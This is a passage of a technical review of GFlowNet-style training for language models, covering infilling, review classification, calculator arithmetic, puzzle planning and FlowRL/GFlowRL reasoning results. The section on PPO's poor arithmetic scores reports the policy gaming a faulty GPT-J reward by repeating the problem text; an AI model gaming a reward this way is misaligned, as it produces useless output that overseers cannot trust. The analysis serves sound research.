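| GFlowNet tuning | 0.184 | 3.4 |

The real sentences got a coherence rating of 4.3. On BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences, the GFlowNet's lead over supervised tuning was within the margin of error. Similarity to a single real sentence is an awkward test for a posterior sampler, since a perfect one would produce many good sentences that the story's writer did not choose. Coherence ratings fit the purpose better, and by that measure the trained model still has plenty of room for improvement. In one story, a bottle of beer bursts in Ken's freezer and he ends up drinking a warm one. One of the model's middle sentences for it, "He decided to stop drinking beer," conflicts with that ending.

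The GFlowNet plausibly outperforms supervised tuning because it can generate any number of sentences for each story and learn from the reward model's score of how well each one fits the ending, while supervised tuning uses only one correct sentence per story. Venkatraman et al. (2024), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Diffusion Models for Vision, Language, and Control*, later applied a related loss to text infilling with a diffusion language model, which does not write from left to right.

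### Classifying film reviews from a few labels

Hu and colleagues next had GPT-J decide whether a sentence from a film review states facts about the film or expresses an opinion. Without examples it was right 51.7 percent of the time, close to chance. The GFlowNet learned to complete "This review is …" with a reason of one to five tokens, and the original model then chose the label. At test time, ten sampled reasons produced ten votes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs for the main methods:

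| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet tuning | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then a supervised step | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| GFlowNet, buffer not filled in advance | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |
| The same, without voting | 63.9 | 65.9 | 75.4 |

GFlowNet tuning alone scored 7 points higher than supervised tuning with 10 labels and 12 points higher with 20, but 2 points lower with 50. Adding the supervised step, the maximization step of expectation-maximization, raised the GFlowNet score by about 4 points with 10 labels, lowered it by 2 with 20, and raised it to match supervised tuning with 50.

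The last two rows matter more for understanding the method. Before training, Hu and colleagues showed the model each review with its label, asked for reasons connecting them, and put these reasons in the replay buffer. Without this preparation, the GFlowNet did no better than supervised tuning at 10 or 20 labels and fell almost 13 points behind at 50. The comparison is still fair in that the model wrote the reasons itself, without extra human work, but most of the advantage came from supplying good candidates at the start. In the runs without a prepared buffer, voting over ten samples added only 1 to 3 points.

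Many of the sampled reasons were also vague. For subjective reviews, the two most common were "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience", with 26 percent of the samples each. The first also made up 7 percent of the samples for objective reviews. A posterior can favor such phrases because the probability of a reason depends on how likely the language model is to generate it as well as how well it explains the label. Suppose the model gives "about a movie review" a prior of 0.1 and a 50 percent chance of leading to the right label, while "expressing personal feelings" has a prior of 0.02 and a 90 percent chance. Multiplying these gives 0.05 for the vague reason and 0.018 for the informative one, so a correct sampler produces the vague one nearly three times as often.

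### Arithmetic with a calculator

The arithmetic task produced the largest gains. GPT-J had to solve problems such as 6 − 0 − 4 − 8 with a calculator that handles only two numbers at a time. Whenever the model writes an equals sign, the calculator inserts the result, so the model has to plan a chain such as 6 − 0 = 6, 6 − 4 = 2, 2 − 8 = −6. Training used 1,000 problems of three or four numbers with their answers, plus 50 demonstrations with the working written out. Problems with five numbers tested whether the skill carried over to longer chains. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

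| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 demonstrations in the buffer | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, 25 demonstrations | 48.8 | 56.8 | 24.6 |
| GFlowNet, 10 demonstrations | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet, no demonstrations | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

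The comparison with supervised tuning is more convincing. Supervised tuning needs problems with written-out working, whereas the GFlowNet can also learn from problems that come with only an answer. This is a benefit of treating the working as a hidden variable, but the GFlowNet is not the only method that can learn from answers alone. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues proposed sampling many chains of reasoning, keeping those that reach the right answer and fine-tuning on them. Hu and colleagues cite this approach and note that it does not guarantee diversity, but they did not include it in the comparison.

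The results also provide little evidence about whether diverse reasoning helps. The final answer came from a vote over ten chains, but the appendix lists a sampling temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, a model that would otherwise sample two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent samples the first 98 percent of the time, so the ten chains would mostly be alike. Training also lowered the reward temperature from 1.1 to 0.5. Under the formula used for sentence continuation, the final target was proportional to the square of the posterior, which gives more weight to the most probable chains.

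### Why PPO did so badly

Hu and colleagues blame the reward. GPT-J is a poor judge of arithmetic, and they had to put three worked examples in front of each problem before it scored correct chains reasonably well. PPO still found strings that scored better than correct working:

| Problem | PPO's output | Log reward of PPO's output | Log reward of the correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 9 + 8 | 1 − 9 − 8 | −13.17 | −27.75 |
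| 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | −2.39 | −11.72 |
| 7 − 5 + 8 − 0 − 6 | 7 − 5 + | −1.22 | −7.99 |

None of these outputs uses the calculator. They mostly repeat the problem, and language models tend to give repetition a high probability. PPO found outputs with high rewards, as intended, but the reward was wrong. Korbak and colleagues treat a wrong reward as a separate problem from distribution collapse, which can happen even when the reward is right.

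The table contradicts the second half of the explanation, that the GFlowNet avoided this trap by matching the whole distribution instead of settling on one mode. For the second problem, the log rewards differ by 9.33, so a sampler that matched the reward exactly would write "8 + 7 + 2 + 7" about 11,000 times for every correct chain. Squaring the reward would make the imbalance far worse. A model that solves 95 percent of three-number problems therefore can't be close to the distribution that its reward defines.

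A more likely explanation is that the demonstrations kept the GFlowNet away from the bad strings. Its buffer held correct chains from the first step, and the loss constrains only texts that appear in training. The buffer keeps the candidates with the highest rewards, so if the model had often produced high-scoring repetitions, they would have displaced the correct chains. The runs with fewer demonstrations fit this explanation. With none, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO at every problem length. The paper attributes that failure to the difficulty of finding good chains without examples, which may also have contributed.

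The 50 demonstrations clearly helped the GFlowNet, but PPO had no buffer in which to store them. PPO could have started from a model already fine-tuned on them, but the paper reports no such run. It also gives only one set of PPO hyperparameters and no search over alternatives, although for supervised tuning on the film reviews the team tried two learning rates and reported the better one. This matters because PPO is hard to tune. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO's results depend heavily on such choices and that some of them need extensive experimentation.

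The appendix therefore shows that the reward was faulty and that the GFlowNet needed its demonstrations. Finding out whether the GFlowNet loss is better than PPO would still require a comparison that gives both methods the same demonstrations and some tuning. PPO works reasonably well on mathematics when the reward comes from checking the final answer. In *FlowRL* (2025), it raised the average mathematics score of a model with 7 billion parameters by about 9 points, to 32.

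### What held up in later work

Hu and colleagues expected their conclusions to hold for larger models, perhaps more strongly, but lacked the resources to check. Their work did not correct miscalibration, and they named exploration as an unsolved problem for more complicated reasoning. They suggested that future work could use repeated samples to measure the model's uncertainty, but none of the five experiments tested this.

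Of the 2023 findings, the importance of exploration has the strongest support from later work. In *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) had a model with 1 billion parameters write arithmetic expressions equal to 24, a task whose correct answers they could list in full. Trajectory balance with an ordinary replay buffer gave correct expressions every time, but only about 5 different ones. When they filled the buffer from the complete list, the same loss produced about 5,200 different expressions, or 81 percent of the total, with 92 percent accuracy. *GFlowPO* (2026), which uses a GFlowNet to write prompts for language models, also reports higher average accuracy when the buffer is filled with varied candidates before training.

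Wang and colleagues also confirmed that GFlowNet losses produce more diverse outputs than reward maximization. On a molecule task, PPO converged to a single output and GRPO to a few, while the GFlowNet losses kept producing many. On the task of writing expressions equal to 24, PPO and GRPO almost never found a correct answer.

Subtrajectory balance, the loss that Hu and colleagues used, did less well than trajectory balance. It compares many pairs of positions in a text, and every comparison involves the probability of stopping. Wang and colleagues found that a model can reduce this loss by shifting its stopping probabilities while learning little about which tokens to write. With subtrajectory balance, only 33 percent of the molecules from their smallest model were valid, against nearly 100 percent with trajectory balance. Larger models produced 31 percent valid molecules at 3 billion parameters,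 39 percent at 8 billion and 80 percent at 32 billion, so scale reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the expression task, accuracy with subtrajectory balance stayed below 1 percent even when the buffer was filled from the complete list of correct answers. Later work on large reasoning models, such as FlowRL and *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses forms of trajectory balance and bases the reward on checked answers instead of the model's own likelihood.

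The advantage from very small amounts of data has been harder to reproduce. Miller (2024), in *Diversity Seeking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the 2023 method to Mistral-7B with 16 school mathematics problems and no calculator. He drew 20 solutions for each test problem at four sampling temperatures:

| Training | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
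| None | 26.8% | 25.6% | 23.1% | 19.6% |
| 10 epochs | 26.9% | 27.1% | 26.6% | 22.1% |
| 23 epochs | 16.5% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 12.8% |
| 30 epochs | 21.0% | 18.9% | 18.1% | 14.7% |

Training for ten epochs gave a small gain, mostly at higher temperatures, but longer training made the model clearly worse than it had been at the start. The correct solutions still became more varied in their wording, especially after 30 epochs. *Proof Flow* (2024) stayed close to the original setup but applied it to formal proofs. The model solved many more problems after GFlowNet tuning than before tuning, but supervised tuning solved as many or more.

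## Puzzle solving from few examples and training on stored samples

In the 2023 experiments, the model generated short texts one token at a time. *Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to puzzles that take several moves to solve. It treated each move as one step, so a solution is a path through the states of the puzzle.

### A solution as a path

Suppose an orange block sits on a blue one, which sits on a red one, and the goal is to have red on top of blue. The language model reads the current arrangement and the goal, then writes a move, such as unstacking the orange block. A language model given a second prompt then works out the new arrangement, and the model chooses its next move. For a Rubik's Cube, a simulator works out the new arrangement instead. This block puzzle takes six moves and has at least two solutions, because the blue block can go either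 on the table or on the orange block before the red one goes on top of it. After training, the model produced the first plan with probability 0.47 and the second with 0.46.

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same state, as they can when building molecules. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, every correct solution ends in the same state. The reward fixes the total flow into that state but not how the flow divides among the paths. Yu and colleagues divide the flow equally among the states immediately before it. This split adds a factor to their loss, which is otherwise the variance form of trajectory balance.

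In block stacking, a plan that reaches the goal earns 100 points. Every plan also earns a bonus that grows with the probability the language model gives to each move. Six moves with probability 0.5 each add about 13 points. The bonus gives the model something to learn from before it has solved anything, but it also makes failed plans part of the target. Suppose two plans succeed and 100 fail, all with this bonus and different final arrangements. A model that sampled plans exactly in proportion to their reward would succeed only 15 percent of the time. The team found that too large a bonus lowers accuracy. This reward is not a prior times a likelihood, so the target is not strictly a posterior.

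Early in training, a model that learns only from its own plans rarely encounters a successful one. The team therefore mixed in random moves, kept high-reward plans in a replay buffer and added a local search. The search takes the best plan in a batch, deletes its last few moves and completes it with random legal ones, keeping a new plan only if its reward is higher than the original's. Good plans tend to go wrong late, so the search keeps the beginning and tries several new endings. Random moves also take little compute because the language model doesn't have to generate them. For the Game of 24, where language models seldom find solutions, the team supplied correct ones from a Python program.

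### Results with 15 to 50 training problems

All the fine-tuned models started from Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. A problem counts as solved if at least one of several attempts is correct, a measure known as pass@k. For six-move block puzzles, there were 15 training problems and 99 test problems, and the fine-tuned models made 40 attempts at each:

| Method | Solved | Distinct correct plans per solved problem | Seconds per plan |
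|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 29.6% | 1.02 | 3.7 |
| Tree-of-Thoughts search, repeated | 31.3% | 1.06 | 44 |
| RAP, a slower planning search | 69.7% | not reported | 466 |
| Supervised tuning | 34.7% | 1.04 | 4.1 |
| Supervised tuning, then PPO | 24.6% | 1.08 | 4.0 |
| Supervised tuning, then the token-level GFlowNet of 2023 | 40.7% | 1.05 | 4.1 |
| GFlowNet over moves | 78.4% | 1.33 | 14.0 |

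The GFlowNet over moves also did better on puzzles longer than those it was trained on. After training on four-move puzzles, it solved 65.7 percent of six-move puzzles, compared with 28.3 percent for supervised tuning. But its training took about four times as long as PPO's and 35 times as long as supervised tuning.

The gains on other tasks were smaller. Distinct correct solutions per solved problem are in parentheses:

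| Task | Training problems | Attempts | Supervised tuning | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20 | 20 | 29.0% (1.18) | 48.0% (1.30) |
| Small Rubik's Cube | 15 | 10 | 1.8% (1.00) | 10.9% (1.29) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 50 | 4 | 52.7% (1.13) | 57.4% (1.26) |

On grid puzzles, where the task is to find the rule that turns one row of colored cells into another, the GFlowNet solved 50.4 percent and prompting solved 39.5 percent; no other fine-tuned model was compared. The logic puzzle experiments compared the GFlowNet with Zelikman and colleagues' simpler method of fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions, which the 2023 experiments had left out. The GFlowNet gave a fully correct proof for 54.6 percent of the puzzles, and the simpler method did so for 54.0 percent. When the models were trained on puzzles about animals and tested on puzzles about numbers, the GFlowNet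 scored 28.9 percent and the simpler method 24.6 percent.

The counts of distinct solutions are harder to interpret, because a model that is right more often has more chances to show a second solution. Suppose a puzzle has two correct plans and a model produces them equally often, but only 1 percent of its attempts are correct. With 40 attempts per puzzle, it would solve 33 percent of such puzzles and average 1.10 distinct plans on the ones it solved. If 5 percent of its attempts were correct, it would solve 87 percent and average 1.46, even though it still produced the two plans equally often. Some of the gap between 1.04 and 1.33 in block stacking could therefore come from accuracy alone. School mathematics is a better test because the two accuracies are close, and the GFlowNet still led there by 1.26 to 1.13 on 50 problems that the team compared by hand.

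A stronger model can also produce more varied solutions without any GFlowNet training. With five examples in its prompt, GPT-4o solved 59 percent of the Game of 24 problems and found an average of 1.61 distinct solutions for each. Yu and colleagues did not compare the counts with a full list of solutions, so it is unclear how much of the target distribution their model covered.

### Searching and training in parallel

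In on-policy training, each update must wait for the model to write a new batch of answers, which takes much longer than scoring them. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated writing answers from training, so that training could continue on slightly old answers, using ordinary reinforcement learning objectives. Bartoldson and colleagues did this with trajectory balance, whose optimum doesn't depend on where the answers come from.

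In the main experiments, three processors search while a fourth trains. Each searcher uses a slightly outdated copy of the model to write 20 or 24 answers to each prompt, then scores and stores them. The trainer draws prompts from the shared buffer, with 20 stored answers for each, and updates the model. Every few updates, the searchers deliver their new answers and receive the latest weights.

For each prompt, the trainer selects answers either by recency, from only the latest delivery, or by reward, from any point in training. When selecting by reward, it either favors high-scoring answers or draws high- and low-scoring ones equally often. The team warns that training only on high-scoring answers can cause mode collapse. The trainer selected by recency 95 percent of the time in the mathematics runs and 50 percent in preference tuning.

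The trainer estimates log Z from the 20 answers, as in the variance form, so the estimate depends on which answers the trainer selects unless the sampler is already perfect. For the model that answers "faulty gauge" 80 percent of the time, the estimate was −4.70 when averaged over the model's own samples, and it is −4.24 for a buffer with equal numbers of all three explanations. With either estimate, the update makes "faulty gauge" less likely and the other two explanations more likely.

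The mathematics runs started from a 1-billion-parameter model that solved 40.3 percent of GSM8K problems. After 82 minutes of training on four processors, it averaged 54.6 percent over three runs. The fastest competing method was the asynchronous system of Noukhovitch and colleagues with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It scored 1.8 points lower and took 1.5 times as long. Only VinePPO, a variant of PPO, reached similar accuracy, and it took nearly 50 times as long, as estimated from its published step times.

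For preference tuning, the models learned to summarize Reddit posts. Training was about five times faster than with asynchronous DPO. A 410-million-parameter model had a win rate of 86 percent, the same as with PPO and one percentage point higher than with DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

These two experiments do not show whether diversity rose at equal accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues reported no measure of diversity for either task, and the mathematics score comes from a single answer per problem, generated by taking the most probable token at each position. There is also little reason to expect greater diversity in mathematics. By the end of training β was 0.004, so the target made a correct answer e^250 times as probable as a wrong one that was equally likely under the reference model. Between two correct answers, it kept the reference model's relative probabilities, as KL-regularized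 reinforcement learning does.

### Is it the target or the stored samples?

Most of the evidence suggests that the choice of training samples matters more than the target distribution. The speed-ups reported by Bartoldson and colleagues come mainly from searching and training at the same time. They can't come from an unusual target, because KL-regularized PPO and DPO have the same kind of optimum. Old answers were not especially useful. In preference tuning, the win rate was 67 percent when 40 percent of prompts had recent answers, 82 percent when half did, and 80 percent when 60 percent did. The mathematics runs needed even fresher data, and about 95 percent of their training answers were at most three updates old.

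Trajectory balance and its relatives seem to tolerate longer delays than standard methods. Fawkes and Hartford trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answers that were 50 updates old. Standard GRPO could not be used at that delay, and an optimized version of PPO gave inconsistent results across models. Their own losses worked without probability ratios or clipping. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on language models as still almost entirely on-policy, partly because probability ratios often make learning unstable.

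Stored data can also help other kinds of reinforcement learning. *ReFlow* (2026) found that stored data can make updates less noisy, though this doesn't guarantee better training overall. In *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), a model that writes algorithms kept improving for longer when it could return to prompts that had led to breakthroughs.

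Yu and colleagues removed parts of their system while leaving the reward unchanged. On six-move block puzzles, the results were:

| Version | Solved | Distinct correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.4% | 1.33 |
| No replay buffer | 72.4% | 1.24 |
| No local search | 53.9% | 1.31 |
| Neither | 34.3% | 1.15 |

Without the buffer and the local search, the GFlowNet solved no more problems than supervised tuning, even though its target was unchanged. It still found slightly more distinct plans, 1.15 against 1.04, possibly because of its target. But with nucleus sampling, a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens, supervised tuning found 1.12 distinct plans and solved 42.1 percent of the problems.

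Stored samples can also reduce diversity. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to write expressions equal to 24, an ordinary replay buffer led to only about 5 different correct ones, compared with about 5,200 with the complete list. With the same loss and target, a replay scheme that favored high rewards in a different way led to 104, and one that also selected for dissimilar expressions and a range of lengths led to 642. When a buffer holds only a few high-scoring samples, the model trains on them repeatedly and produces them more often, so new samples add little variety.

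*GFlowPO* varied both the training objective and the reuse of samples. In this system, one language model writes instructions for another. The reward for an instruction is the number of training examples that the second model then gets right, multiplied by the reference model's probability of the instruction. Testing an instruction is expensive, so it pays to store the result. An optional memory also copies three earlier instructions into the writer's prompt. Average accuracy on ten tasks, in percent, was:

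| Training of the writer | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 74.4 |
| Imitating stored instructions, weighted by reward | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| GFlowNet, on-policy | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| GFlowNet, off-policy | 75.2 | 80.2 |

With the same stored data, the GFlowNet loss beat weighted imitation by 1.9 points without the memory and 5.8 points with it. Reusing samples improved the GFlowNet by only 0.8 and 2.2 points, respectively, so the objective mattered more than reuse here. However, imitation is a weaker baseline than PPO with a KL penalty, and the task is to find one good instruction rather than to sample many. Before training, the full system fills its buffer with 400 instructions from the untrained writer. Without this step, its accuracy fell from 80.2 to 74.3 percent, about the same as with no training.

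To isolate the effect of the loss, an experiment would have to train a KL-regularized method with the same target and stored samples as the GFlowNet. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Malkin, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) did this with small networks that sampled graphs. Exploratory samples made trajectory balance far more accurate and reverse KL less accurate, so in that case the benefit depended on both the samples and the loss.

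## FlowRL and GFlowRL: reward matching in large reasoning models

Reasoning models write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In September 2025, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere published FlowRL, which applied trajectory balance to this training. A Microsoft Research team revised the method as GFlowRL in July 2026, after finding that the learned estimate of log Z did little to help and made training unstable.

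### GRPO, the usual method

Both papers mainly compare their methods with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program marks each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update changes the probability of an answer's tokens in proportion to that advantage. Clipping keeps the model close to the version that wrote the answers, and an optional KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. PPO is similar, but it trains a second network to predict the reward instead of using the group's average.

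Every correct answer in a group gets the same advantage. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that without a penalty, any policy that is always correct is optimal, whether it uses one method or spreads its answers across all of them. The objective therefore does nothing to counteract the drift toward a single answer that Sinha and colleagues described.

### The FlowRL loss

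For an answer y of |y| tokens, the loss is

w × (log Z(x) + (1/|y|) log π(y|x) − β r̂ − (1/|y|) log π_ref(y|x))²

Both papers multiply the reward by β, so their β is the inverse of the one used so far, and a larger value makes the target sharper. Without w, the hat on r and the two divisions by |y|, this is trajectory balance with the reward π_ref exp(βr).

A small, randomly initialized three-layer network outputs log Z(x) as a single number. Its input is the average of the language model's final-layer hidden states over the prompt tokens.

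The normalized reward r̂ is GRPO's advantage. With β at 15, a correct answer in the group above contributes 26.0 and a wrong one −8.7. Normalizing also changes the target during training, because the gap in r̂ between right and wrong answers is 3.0 when one answer in eight is correct and 2.0 when four are. A true posterior for a given problem would not depend on how often the current model solves it.

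The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so its magnitude grows with length. Dividing by |y| corrects for this. *FlowRL* reports that without the division, answers of up to 8,000 tokens led to exploding gradients.

The weight w is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older version that generated it, clipped to stay near 1. Trajectory balance does not require this ratio in theory, but removing w lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 35.6 to 26.7 percent.

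On fresh answers, the gradient of this loss is easy to compare with GRPO's. Dividing it by 2β shows that FlowRL makes GRPO's update with the advantage r̂ replaced by

r̂ − (1/β) × (1/|y|) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (log Z(x))/β

The middle term penalizes the average per-token drift from the reference model, with a weight of 1/15. The last term is a baseline. In this regime, FlowRL is therefore GRPO with a per-token KL penalty and a learned baseline, apart from differences in clipping.

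### FlowRL's results

The mathematics runs started from base models of the Qwen2.5 family. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, with 16 answers to each problem, in percent:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |

FlowRL's lead over GRPO comes almost entirely from three benchmarks, MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad, where it scored 8 to 10 points higher with the 7-billion-parameter model and 17 to 19 points higher with the 32-billion-parameter model. On problems from the 2023 AMC, an American school competition, it scored 10 points lower than GRPO with the smaller model and 3 points lower with the larger. Some baselines also did surprisingly badly. The larger model scored 19.0 percent on Minerva after GRPO training, 8 points less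 than before, so FlowRL's advantage there may be partly that it did less damage to the model's existing abilities.

The code experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model. FlowRL solved 37.4 percent of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 35.1 percent for PPO and 32.8 percent for GRPO. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, FlowRL reached a rating of 1549, compared with 1403 for PPO and 1314 for GRPO. On HumanEval+, an easier test, FlowRL scored 83.3, PPO 82.3 and GRPO 80.1.

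To measure diversity, the team had each model attempt every AIME problem 16 times (AIME is a harder school math competition), and GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of approaches from 1 to 5. FlowRL's rating was nearly double that of PPO, the highest-rated baseline.

### Random numbers in place of log Z

Liu and colleagues doubted that a few hundred updates were enough to train the network for log Z. The language model gets the same number of updates, but its billions of parameters are already trained and need only small changes, while the network starts untrained. They replaced the network's output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which matched the values it had been producing. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 36.19 percent with random numbers and 35.63 percent with the network.

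The rearranged gradient suggests why. With β at 15, noise in log Z with a standard deviation of 1 changes an answer's effective advantage by about 0.07, while the advantages have a standard deviation of 1. Group normalization has already centered the rewards, so a further baseline adds little.

At 32 billion parameters, the run with random numbers scored lower than the run with the network, 44.73 percent against 48.39. The network may have helped the larger model, but the difference could also be chance. At 7 billion parameters the averages were nearly equal, yet the run with random numbers was 8 points ahead on AMC problems and 5 behind on Minerva. If two such similar procedures can differ that much on single benchmarks, FlowRL's 3-point lead over GRPO at 7 billion parameters is less certain than it looks.

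The evidence that FlowRL is unstable is stronger. In its public training log, the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps and peaked near 10¹⁷, while the gradients of GRPO and GFlowRL never exceeded 6.2. Liu and colleagues list settings that shrink any gradient larger than 1 before applying it, which probably explains how FlowRL could learn at all. They blame the learned log Z for the large gradients. That is plausible, but they don't report gradient sizes for the run with random numbers, which would have tested it. The explanation also fits poorly with the random numbers they used, since values of log Z around 1 are too small to produce such gradients by themselves.

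Another experiment compared GRPO, FlowRL and GFlowRL on an artificial target with three separate peaks in a 100-dimensional space. After 500 steps, GRPO had concentrated on one peak. FlowRL's samples were close to uniform, with or without the learned log Z, and so missed the peaks. GFlowRL spread its samples over the peaks. This is the closest either paper comes to checking a sampler against a known distribution, but the comparison relies on plots and the target has little in common with text.

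### An average over the group

GFlowRL estimates log Z much as the variance form of trajectory balance does. It averages βr + log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x) over the group of answers and treats the result as a constant.

At the first update, the model and the reference model are identical, so the average is β times the group's mean reward. With β at 8 and two correct answers out of eight, log Z is 2, and the residuals are −6 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones. GRPO's advantages, 1.73 and −0.58, have the same three-to-one ratio with the signs reversed. Since a negative residual raises an answer's probability, both methods start by moving the model in the same direction. Their updates differ later, as the model drifts from the reference and GFlowRL starts to penalize the drift.

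Like the variance loss, the group average gives no signal when all the answers are alike. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), which trains diffusion language models with a learned Z, similarly objects that a target estimated by normalizing within the sampled group narrows when the samples do.

GFlowRL also clips the residual so that no single answer can dominate an update, and it allows larger positive residuals than negative ones. Liu and colleagues say this lets training raise the probability of rare correct answers more forcefully. But by their own formulas, a positive residual lowers an answer's probability, so the wider limit favors lowering the probability of wrong answers. Without the clip, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.02 percent instead of 40.92, so the clip accounts for 3.9 of the 5.3 points by which GFlowRL beat FlowRL.

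The average mathematics scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23.02 | 32.48 | 35.63 | 40.92 |
| 32 billion | 22.68 | 38.34 | 48.39 | 50.42 |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | 74.52 | 75.78 | diverged | 78.32 |
| 235 billion, mixture of experts | 81.29 | 82.40 | diverged | 83.35 |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, which adds noise to training. On a 235-billion-parameter model of this kind, GFlowRL ran for 30 training steps and GRPO for 100. GFlowRL was still improving when the team stopped. It led on all six benchmarks, but its average lead was under one point and was reported without error bars.

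The gap of 8.4 points at 7 billion parameters is hard to interpret. The GRPO, PPO and FlowRL scores in this comparison match those in *FlowRL* to the hundredth of a point, so they almost certainly come from the earlier runs. Those runs used 8 answers per problem in training and a temperature of 0.6 in testing, while Liu and colleagues list 16 answers and a temperature of 1.0 for theirs. Training with more answers per problem could by itself explain some of the gap.

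Two other ways of handling log Z did much worse. A single learned value for all prompts reached 29.53 percent. Liu and colleagues report that the variance loss barely improved on the untrained model, and their results list it at 25.34 percent. Yet on fresh answers, the variance loss and a fixed group average have the same gradient, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The difference between 25 and 41 percent must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the clip, the treatment of length or the training settings.

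On code, GFlowRL raised the 7-billion-parameter model's Codeforces rating to 1646. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 2048, 112 points higher than DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with an improved version of GRPO. With 16 attempts at each of 408 problems, GFlowRL solved 257 and DeepCoder 151. Four problems that Liu and colleagues print as examples suggest that most of this difference probably comes from greater skill rather than better coverage. GFlowRL solved them in 37 to 93 percent of its attempts and DeepCoder in none, whereas a sampler that had only preserved some rare methods would solve such problems occasionally.

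In their diversity test, with a newer model as judge, GRPO scored 1.21 out of 5, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. These scores include wrong approaches as well as right ones. *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different judge and base model and reported 3.93 for GRPO itself. This kind of training is also used to find varied test prompts for safety tuning.

### What dividing by length does to the target

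The stated posterior in both papers is π_ref(y|x) exp(βr)/Z, the target that trajectory balance has without the division by length. With the division, a residual of zero means that log Z + (1/|y|) log(π/π_ref) − βr = 0. Multiplying by |y| and rearranging gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(|y| (βr − log Z))

Z, which was the sum of the rewards, is now whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its effect now depends on the length of the answer.

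If all answers have the same length, the formula is the stated posterior with β multiplied by that length. With 1,000-token answers and a β of 8, a correct answer becomes e^8000 times as probable as a wrong one to which the reference model assigns the same probability. The target therefore puts almost all its probability on correct answers, and changing β has almost no effect on it.

If lengths differ, the target also favors some correct answers over others. Suppose a problem has a short solution of 500 tokens and a long one of 1,500, and the reference model writes them equally often. The stated posterior would keep them equal. In the formula above, wrong answers disappear and the correct ones have to grow until they fill the whole distribution. Each correct answer grows by a factor of e^(c|y|), where c = β − log Z is the same for all of them, so the long solution grows by the cube of the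 short one's factor. If the reference model solves the problem 30 percent of the time, the short solution's probability rises by a factor of 1.7 and the long one's by a factor of 5.0. The harder the problem, the more growth it takes to fill the distribution and the larger the distortion:

| Reference model's success rate | Stated posterior, short : long | Target after length division |
|---|---|---|
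| 90% | 50 : 50 | 47 : 53 |
| 30% | 50 : 50 | 26 : 74 |
| 2% | 50 : 50 | 5 : 95 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this distortion in an appendix but call it mild, because lengths vary only modestly within a group of answers to the same reasoning problem. They give no figures for the variation. Both papers also justify the division as a way to balance long answers against short ones, which would be unnecessary if lengths were nearly equal. Even modest variation can matter. With solutions of 900 and 1,100 tokens, the longer one would be 1.3 times as probable as the shorter one when the reference model succeeds 30 percent of the time, and 2.2 times as probable when it succeeds 2 percent of the time. Their argument is reasonable for problems the model often solves, but weak for those where a rare solution matters most.

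*PowerFlow* derives the same kind of tilt for a related loss, whose target is the base model's own distribution raised to a power. Chen and colleagues prove that among all distributions with a given average length, the tilted one is closest to the intended target in KL divergence. In a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, they found that the tilt reversed the intended order of about 9 percent of answer pairs. Leaving out the division did not work, because the model's answers quickly shrank to almost nothing.

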